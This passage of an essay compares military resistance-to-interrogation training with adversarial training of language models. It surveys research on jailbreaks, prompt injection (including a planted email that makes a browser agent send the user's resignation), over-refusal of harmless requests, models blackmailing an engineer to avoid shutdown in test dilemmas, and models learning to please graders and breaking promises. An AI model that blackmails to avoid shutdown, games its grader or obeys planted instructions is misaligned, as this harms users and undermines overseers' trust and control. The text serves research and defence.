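The formula gives no guarantee about attacks outside Δ. For photographs, researchers can define Δ fairly naturally, for instance by letting each pixel change only slightly. Language has no obvious equivalent, since one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests for the same thing may share no words.

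Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain how the aim changes too. A classifier should keep giving the same label when the pixels change. A language model should avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt, so the loss compares two probabilities:

$$L = \log p(\text{harmful answer}) - \log p(\text{refusal})$$

The attacker tries to raise this number and the training lowers it. In this version the attacker alters the lists of numbers into which the model converts words, because a computer can search those much faster than it can search sentences. Another term in the formula penalises the model if training changes its answers to ordinary prompts.

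Hu and colleagues also explain why a model may withstand an elaborate attack and then fail on a plainly worded request. Training can miss the worst change to an example, or it can include too few examples to represent the ways people write. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the first problem and neglected the second. To address this, they take a harmful answer and have another model generate many prompts that could lead to it.

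If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), the average loss on generated prompts is provably within 2Mε of the average on real ones. This limit is reassuring only if ε is small, which is hard to check because nobody has a complete record of how people phrase harmful requests.

### When the attacker is also a model

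People write attacks slowly, so developers increasingly train a model to write them. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a separate grader scores the exchange. Training rewards the defender for raising the score and the attacker for lowering it.

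Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. A refusal scores zero, so a defender playing its best scores at least zero on average. If some prompt still produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, so the game would not be in equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training does not reach an exact equilibrium in practice. "Safely" here means whatever the grader counts as safe.

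The proof also implies that the defender could easily cheat by refusing everything. To prevent this, half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, and the attacker also earned points for making the defender refuse one of those.

Researchers trained five models this way. For one with 14 billion weights, the share of hostile prompts in one test collection that drew a harmful answer fell from 74 percent to 37 percent. For a version trained on a fixed set of attacks, the share fell only to about 51 percent. Training against fixed attacks had produced nearly perfect scores during training, but that success did not carry over to unfamiliar tests.

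The attacker also learned more when the defender kept changing. Against a fixed defender, 86 percent of its attacks used the same tactic, while in the two-sided game no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. But a different attacker, which planned its approach over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against the 14-billion-weight model 66 percent of the time, down from 76 percent before the training.

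### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested in *CHASE* whether the choice of practice attacks matters. They trained an attacker without showing it any known attacks. Its reward was a score for getting past the defender multiplied by a score for getting an answer to the original harmful question, so asking for something harmless instead brought no reward. They then trained a defender with 8 billion weights on the successful attacks and tested it against five types of attack that were not in its training.

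The researchers scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a harmful answer that was convincing and specific. Training lowered the average score from 0.479 to 0.272, a fall of 43 percent. When they repeated the same training with attacks of one known type, the average fell by only 29 percent. Even that figure makes the narrower training look more effective than it was, because the five types of attack in the test included the one used in that training.

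This is good evidence that practice against varied attacks carries over better, although it comes from one small model. The defence was weakest against an attacker that reads each refusal and tries again, where the harm score fell by only 20 to 28 percent. The defender had practised only on single messages. Further rounds of attack and defence brought the overall reduction to 76 percent, with smaller gains each time.

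How well training protects a model against a new attack seems to depend on how much that attack differs from the ones used in training. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) trained models to keep to correct medical answers when someone pressed them to change them. The models did so in 99.5 to 100 percent of cases when the researchers reworded or translated the pressure, which are small changes from the training attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested larger differences, using models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Standard adversarial training did not reliably protect them against a different class of attack. Training on that class helped, but the benefit usually carried over less well to other classes.

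Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, have defeated many published defences, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

### What developers report about their own models

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. The team generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and put invented private data into them. Automated attackers then planted instructions meant to make the model leak the data. For each successful attack, the team generated an answer that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's.

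The researchers left some tools out of the training to test whether what the model learned carried over to them. The table shows how often three automated attackers, labelled A to C, got the model to leak a passport number. The attackers built new attacks against each version of the model.

| Tool the attack misused | Attacker | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (included in training) | A | 99.8% | 53.6% |
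| Email | B | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | C | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (kept out of training) | A | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | B | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | C | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 89 percent to 42 percent, but attacker A was almost as successful as before with the calendar. The team had also tested 1,799 old prompts, with attacks built against Gemini 2.0 and tools that were not in the training. The success rate of those attacks fell from 92 percent to 18 percent. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

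Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect the newer model's greater ability made some attacks easier, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. The same three attackers also supplied the training examples, so these results are little evidence of how well the model resists an attacker that works in a new way.

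The training caused no noticeable loss of ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public ranking. Shi and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the common view that adversarial training always makes models worse, but they call the training necessary but not sufficient. Adding a warning about private data to the prompt cut attacker A's success with the calendar from 94.6 percent to 6.2 percent. The same warning had held it to 10.8 percent on the older model, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning. The warning could also interfere when a user wants to share private information.

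OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an AI agent that operates a web browser. The company used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could test each attempt on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see, before trying again. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

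After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent against them and gave the updated model to all users. The account includes no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much the update helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing every request would prevent jailbreaks but make a model useless. The realistic danger is over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

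A test that uses only ordinary requests can easily miss a model's tendency to refuse safe ones that look risky. The defender in *CHASE* refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but when Markasserithodi and colleagues gave it 250 risky-looking safe requests, it answered only 44 percent, and only 8 percent of those set in games or fiction. Liu and colleagues found that the same model, before any training against simulated attacks, answered 92 percent on what appears to be the same test. The defender's score for general conversation also dropped, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

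Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction or role-play. The refusals might be a reasonable trade-off for some products, but they mean the defender learned to recognise a style of request instead of the harm in it, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Some forms of adversarial training make models far less willing to answer harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested another group's form on two models. It stopped almost all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent for the first model and from 94.8 percent to 55.2 percent for the second. With Liu and colleagues' own method, both models answered about 95 percent or more. Letting the model reason privately before answering seems to have helped. One model answered 94 percent of a set of suspicious-looking harmless requests with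 that step and 53 percent without it.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that used no harmful requests. The researchers trained a model to agree with 45 statements describing good traits, such as choosing words with care, and to disagree with 21 describing bad ones, while an attacker disturbed the model's internal calculations to push it towards the wrong response. On harmful requests from six test sets, the error rate fell from 6.9 percent to 2.6 percent. Reversing the wanted responses made the model more vulnerable to most attacks than it had been originally, so the content of the statements mattered.

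Le and colleagues are less convincing on over-refusal. They claim better calibration because their model refused 97.3 percent of a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful, while a rival method's model refused 99.6 percent. Someone making such a request would hardly notice the difference.

Refusing more does not guarantee better protection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found practically no correlation (−0.032) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused about 41 percent of the harmless requests and still complied with about 12 percent of the harmful ones. The models came from different developers, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off when someone trains a single model harder.

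Gemini may have avoided much of this drawback because it was trained against planted instructions. The right response to such an instruction is to carry on with the user's task, so the training examples rewarded finishing the work, whereas training against jailbreaks mostly rewards refusal.

### Training on the test, and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training models against these dilemmas also raises the question of whether practice on simulated trouble carries over to other situations, though it is not strictly adversarial training, because nobody had searched for the worst possible version of each dilemma.

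In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe generating about 10,000 examples in which the model faced a dilemma like those in the test and behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they used answers in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with roughly three times as much data.

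The low rates were partly misleading, because training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, since it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

The researchers had more success with examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on the advice also did best overall in the audit, even though it had not been trained to face a dilemma itself.

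Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right often works better than showing it the action alone. The fall from 15 percent to 3 percent supports this conclusion fairly directly, because the dilemmas were of the same kind and mainly the answers differed. The advice experiment is harder to interpret because its examples covered different situations and Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent, so the quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the change of setting.

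Other material that looked nothing like the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on first.

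The experiments used Anthropic's own tests and were run mostly on its older, smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

### Learning what the grader wants

Adversarial training needs a grader to score answers, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developers intended. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

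Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that graders reward a certain style of computer code, while the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers asked both copies to write code and compared how often each used the first style. If the first copy used it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points toward the graders' preference. A model that followed the developer would produce a negative gap. They used two copies because a single one might adopt a style just from reading about it often.

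The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and developers. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers and left the grader out, the gap stayed small.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then couldn't finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour its documents had described as rewarded. The early version was much less affected.

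To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that another group had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which makes it more likely that the method measures what it is meant to. But the main result comes from a single training run and doesn't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training. The study also did not test adversarial training, where the same problem could arise if a model resists practice attacks because it has learned what the grader counts as resistance.

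A related worry is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence about a closely related awareness, that of being graded. Using a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, Anthropic detected this awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor may miss some cases and wrongly flag others. Anthropic also reported that a later model, Fable 5, increasingly tracked whether its training environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour.

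A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so awareness alone does not show that a result is false. The risk of a false result is greatest when a model both recognises tests and tries to please graders. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of text indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers.

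### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a technique for training a model on flawed data, and it shares little more than a name with stress inoculation. Developers may want a model to learn something useful from examples that also contain a bad habit, such as flattering the user. During training they add an instruction to show the bad habit, and they remove the instruction afterwards. The model then tends to show the habit less when nobody asks for it.

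Adversarial training teaches a model to resist harmful instructions by pairing them with good answers. Inoculation prompting pairs them with bad answers, so the model doesn't practise resisting and instead learns to give such answers mainly when told to.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure computer code while instructing them to be malicious. Without that instruction, training on such code can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The inoculated models rarely did so by default, but telling them that they were evil easily brought the behaviour back. Even telling them to write secure code brought it back to some extent.

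In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that the method works better when the instruction strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training begins. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a follow-up study, found that such instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour, possibly because the original model refused to follow them.

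## Where the comparison between soldiers and AI models holds

Some researchers have applied psychological inoculation to language models, but they started from McGuire's work on attitudes. No published work seems to compare the training of AI models with resistance-to-interrogation training or Meichenbaum's stress inoculation. Any lesson that survival schools and AI developers might take from each other is therefore an inference from two bodies of research that developed separately.

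### Attitude inoculation for language models

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, took the vaccine analogy most literally. They collected 1,611 false claims that fact-checkers had debunked, paired each with a correction, and mixed them into truthful training material at a ratio of 5 percent. After training on this mixture, four small models rejected an average of 76 percent of 200 new false claims, up from 46 percent, and lost almost no general knowledge.

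McGuire weakened the attacks in his experiments, but these falsehoods were at full strength, and only the label "false" made them safe to train on. Raza and colleagues leave over-refusal to later work. A model that rejected every claim, true or false, would have scored 100 percent on the rejection test. But the models also improved on a separate test of truthfulness, so indiscriminate rejection probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

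Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, used a version of inoculation that required no retraining. They had each model analyse what a text's writer might be trying to achieve before judging whether the text was disinformation. In English this beat competing methods by an average of 9 percent, though a model that can recognise disinformation may not resist it.

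Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, came closest to testing resistance, because they scored what models did. Five models acted as assistants with simulated tools for payments, messages and calendars. The models received 196 false notices, such as demands for a payment or announcements of a changed location, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Some trials began with a plain warning, and others with a "prebunk", which added examples of misleading messages and their refutations.

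The warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. The prebunks never did better than the warning, even when their examples had the same form as the attacks. So exposure to sample attacks, the part of attitude inoculation that corresponds to the vaccine, added nothing beyond the warning.

Others use the word "inoculation" more loosely. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports that a single published fact-check can move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies McGuire's theory to people who use AI. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko have recommended inoculation prompting for medical models. With this method, a developer would instruct a model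 to produce misinformation while training it on false health claims.

### Teaching the skill before adding pressure

The case for teaching people the skill first rests more on expert advice than on direct trials. *When Seconds Count* (2026), a paper on virtual-reality training for novice physicians, distinguishes between getting used to stress through repetition and learning to recognise and manage one's reactions.

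*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a defence for language models that builds on their existing ability to refuse most harmful requests made in plain words. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" sees the plain request, and the "student" sees the same request disguised by an attack. As the student writes its answer, training moves its choice of each word towards the one the teacher would make at that point. The researchers leave out requests that the teacher would grant, because those give the student no good behaviour to copy.

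Their mathematics shows how much depends on the teacher. Take any point partway through an answer. Let r be the probability that the answer still ends in a refusal, and let K measure how far the student's likely continuations differ from the teacher's. Then

$$|r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{teacher}}| \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

If K is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1, so a student whose teacher recovers 90 percent of the time must recover at least 80 percent of the time. The formula gives no useful guarantee when the teacher recovers 5 percent of the time. The actual training only approximates K, so the formula is better for explaining the method than for guaranteeing how any particular model will behave.

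On this evidence, practice under attack can extend an existing skill to harder conditions but can't teach a missing one. *PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) also describes methods that make attacks gradually harder, much as a school should raise stress in steps. The advice for people and models agrees, but neither field has properly tested whether this order improves resistance.

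The same experiments also offer a parallel to the hard line. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took a model that Hu and colleagues had trained to refuse, and forced it to begin its answer with the first few words of a harmful one. Without the forced opening, it almost always refused. With about eight forced tokens, it stopped refusing directly and mostly produced broken text, though it occasionally complied. The model trained with a teacher still went back to refusing in a substantial share of cases.

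The first model's broken text was useless to an attacker, so the model wasn't exactly defeated. But it had learned to begin a refusal and not to return to one, much like a prisoner who knows to give only his name, rank, service number and date of birth, but has no plan for what to do after he has said more.

### Varying the attacks

In the 2001 transfer experiment, people who had trained under noise also did better under time pressure. The researchers did not test whether training against several stressors carries over better than training against one. Spike Nasmyth waited for a friendly interrogator who never came, which suggests that a single script can be risky, but that is one man's experience.

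AI researchers have tested the effect of varied training directly. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of differently worded training prompts for each harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of their strongest attack fell from 54 to 22 percent. The quality of the prompts mattered too. When the 16 prompts were unlikely to work even on an undefended model, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a wider range of simulated failures made a model more robust.

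Training on one subject can also help with others. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84 percent of new health falsehoods, 62 percent of political ones and 69 percent of scientific ones. Untrained models had rejected 46 percent of a mixed set, so some of the protection probably carried over, although Raza and colleagues, who report these results, write that training on health falsehoods alone will not protect a model against political ones.

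The best counter-evidence comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The model rejected an average of 96.6 percent of attacks after training on three families of harmful prompts, and 96.4 percent after training on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks. Perhaps the method strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse, which would make training on each kind of attack less necessary.

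Training against varied attacks of one kind may also give little protection against another kind. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training against swapped words sometimes made models more vulnerable to inserted content.

The AI evidence mostly favours variety, and the human evidence is consistent with this but doesn't test it. If Hu and colleagues' finding about quality also holds for people, a school would gain more from a few questioners whose methods work on untrained people than from many whose methods don't.

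### Scoring resistance

Few studies of mock captivity scored resistance itself. AI researchers usually count successful attacks. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines a model's resistance as

$$R = 1 - P$$

where P is the share of attempts in which a persuader gets the model to accept a false answer. How intense the persuasion was doesn't enter the score.

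Kanaan and colleagues show why substitutes for this score can mislead. The models they tested rated how much they trusted each notice, then acted on between 27 and 99 percent of the ones they had rated untrustworthy. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for a password or payment, but it acted on 48 percent of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which it gave an average trust rating of 1.7 out of 7. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the models' trust ratings by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 5 percentage points.

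This gap arose partly because the models were obeying the user, who had told them to do what the notice asked. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the models to handle it, they acted on 27 percent of the notices they distrusted, down from 67 percent.

The two fields agree that self-reports can be unreliable, and AI research has gone much further in applying this lesson. A trainee's report that he feels wary or confident probably deserves the same suspicion as a model's trust rating.

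### Satisfying the examiner

The Swedish instructors' hints could teach trainees to look for the response a questioner wants, but nobody has measured whether the hints have this effect. Højmark and colleagues found direct evidence of it in models, where later versions of o3 sided more with the grader.

Kanaan and colleagues found another way a test can overstate a trainee's performance. When they left out the question about trust, which had worked as a hint, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. The question also affected the results when they trained two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct actions. The table shows how often each version carried out a harmful action in 204 real attacks from archives.

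| Model | Trust question first | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Much of the protection disappeared when the models weren't asked the question about trust. The question may simply make suspicious details more prominent, so this doesn't show that the models were trying to please anyone. The practical problem would be the same for a survival school, since a trainee might resist well only while someone prompts him.

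Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a clearer case of a model learning the expected answer more than it learned to refuse. They collected 100,000 replies to plain harmful requests from the model that Hu and colleagues had trained, and 99.7 percent were word for word the same. Training had made the model's usual refusal more likely and other wordings of a refusal much less likely.

### Reasons and commitments

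The Turkish activists coped better than unprepared survivors, but researchers couldn't separate the effect of their commitment from that of the rest of their preparation, because no experiment can give half a group of prisoners a cause to believe in. AI developers can do something similar with models. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on answers that explained its values reduced misbehaviour far more than training it on answers that only showed the right action.

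What a model learns early may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist later training and tend to revert to behavior learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. If so, the effects of rehearsal at the end of training may not last unless the rehearsal fits what the model learned earlier. Stockdale made a loosely similar argument when he recommended a liberal education over last-minute political instruction.

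Explanations don't always help, however. Kanaan and colleagues tried prebunks that contained refutations, but these worked no better than a bare warning. This may be because the refutations addressed particular false messages rather than the model's values.

The evidence from people and models supports the same conclusion, but "commitment" means something different in each case. An activist's commitment is a conviction he may have gone to prison for, while a model's is a pattern of behaviour that developers produced with documents and examples. Nobody knows how similar the two are.

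### Failure teaches models

Stress inoculation depends partly on soldiers' sense of mastery, but training changes a model's weights directly, whether or not the model has anything like confidence. The model's failures are the useful part of its training. Akhondzadeh and colleagues updated their student model on an attacked request only when it had given a harmful answer, and Hu and colleagues' model learned least from attacks that seldom worked.

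The rule that a trainee must experience some success therefore has no obvious equivalent for models. Their training has to guard against a different side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. In one experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, a model trained without ordinary requests answered none of 250 harmless questions that sounded risky. When the training included ordinary requests, it answered 76 percent.

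Too large a dose can also harm a model, by reducing its general knowledge rather than by causing helplessness. When Raza and colleagues raised the share of false claims in one model's training from 5 to 20 percent, the model rejected 85 percent of falsehoods, up from 79 percent, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 57.9 to 55.2.

### Supplying the missing comparison group

The Vietnam survey had almost no untrained prisoners to compare with trained ones, but a developer can copy a model, train the copies differently and give them all the same test. Kanaan and colleagues ran 15,170 trials in their main study alone.

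In their comparison group, practice with genuine notices alone made Llama more likely to carry out harmful actions, apparently because it had practised following instructions in notices. A simple before-and-after test would have missed this. A survival school would find it much harder to notice if classroom lessons or fitness training had some unexpected effect on resistance.

Testing one model a million times measures that model precisely but reveals little about whether the same training would work again. A new training run is closer to a new trainee than another test is, and Kanaan and colleagues did three runs per method. For Llama without the trust question, the margin of error across those runs ranged from a 62-point reduction in harmful actions to an 8-point increase.

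### Attacking identical copies

An attacker can also start again with a fresh copy that has no memory of the last attempt. If each attempt has the same small chance p of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, someone who repeats the request 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting it to comply at least once. After the training by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, most of the elaborate attacks they tried on a Llama model failed completely, but simply repeating the plain harmful request still produced a harmful answer for 5 of 100 behaviours.

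A prisoner remembers the last session, may recover between sessions and can warn the man in the next cell, whereas an attacker can reset a model by starting a new conversation. But a captor can wear a prisoner down over months, and a model starts each conversation unaffected by earlier ones unless it has some form of memory. An attack that works on one copy of a model will also usually work on the rest, whereas prisoners differ from one another. Developers have one advantage over survival schools, which is that they can retrain the model after an attack and replace every copy they run.

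### Stress without hormones

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "stress" to mean pressures that researchers add to a conversation round by round, in an order that affects the result. This resembles the form of an interrogation, but models have no established counterpart to a trainee's racing heart and raised cortisol. Breathing exercises, relaxation and learning to tolerate a pounding heart therefore don't carry over to models. Attitude inoculation is closer to adversarial training, since both deal with the content of an attack.

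McCain's objection that mock captivity can't be realistic is also weaker for AI models. A trainee always knows he is on a course, but a simulated attack on an AI assistant can use the same email a criminal would send, so it can match a real attack almost exactly. The model might still detect the test from other clues.

### Staying open to correction

A prisoner of war has to give his interrogator only his name, rank, service number and date of birth, whereas a model has to resist users who manipulate it and still accept correction from users who spot a mistake. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that training models only to resist persuasion made them worse at accepting good corrections, while training them only to accept good corrections made them easier to mislead. Only training on both kinds of case consistently improved both abilities.

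Another approach trains a model to answer the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared two forms of it. Training on the model's outputs protected better against jailbreaks, while training on its internal activity barely changed how often it refused harmless requests. However, the title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a serious drawback. A user's correct objection is also a cue, and a model that has learned to ignore cues in general may ignore it too.

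The warning that Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini had a similar drawback. It cut harmful actions from 29 to 7 percent, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the model completed from 89 to 48 percent. This drawback matters less for a prisoner, who loses little by refusing half of his captor's honest requests.

Prisoners had to accept instructions from their senior officers, which usually came through the wall in a code the guards weren't supposed to know. A model often receives both the attack and the correction as text from the same user in the same conversation.

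### A new kind of pressure

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes an experiment that a survival school could imitate. Researchers trained a model against one kind of pressure, a user's suggestion that a particular answer might be right. They then tested it on other kinds, such as a user asking "Are you sure?" or a prompt containing an argument for a wrong answer. They measured how much more often the model gave the favoured answer with the pressure than without it. For comparison, they gave a control model similar training without the pressure.

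| Pressure in the test | Before training | Control | Trained against suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Other kinds, on average | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Compared with the control, practice removed about four fifths of the effect of the familiar pressure and just under a third of the effect of the unfamiliar ones. In percentage points, the two gains were similar (13 and 11). Results varied considerably across the unfamiliar pressures, and on one of them the trained model did no better than the control.

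Suppose one group of trainees practises only against a questioner who shouts and calls them liars, while a second group spends the same hours answering questions without any hostility. Both groups then face a polite questioner who offers them coffee and mentions things their crewmates have supposedly told him. Someone who doesn't know how they trained counts what each trainee gives away.

The model's results make it plausible that some of a soldier's training would transfer to a polite interrogation, but they can't be used to predict how much. The trainee might stay calmer because she has already coped with something worse, or she might become less guarded because nobody is shouting. If the questioner offered her coffee, she could recognise it as a technique if an instructor had explained why interrogators do this. The questioner would also change his approach when it failed, whereas the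 model faced a fixed set of prompts.

The right response to the new pressure is also easier to define for the trainee than for the model. The interrogator who offers her coffee is still the enemy, even if everything he says about her crewmates is true. A user who asks a model "Are you sure?" may have found a real mistake, so the researchers would need a second test, with users who are right, to find out whether the model had become better at resisting false objections or just less willing to change its answers.
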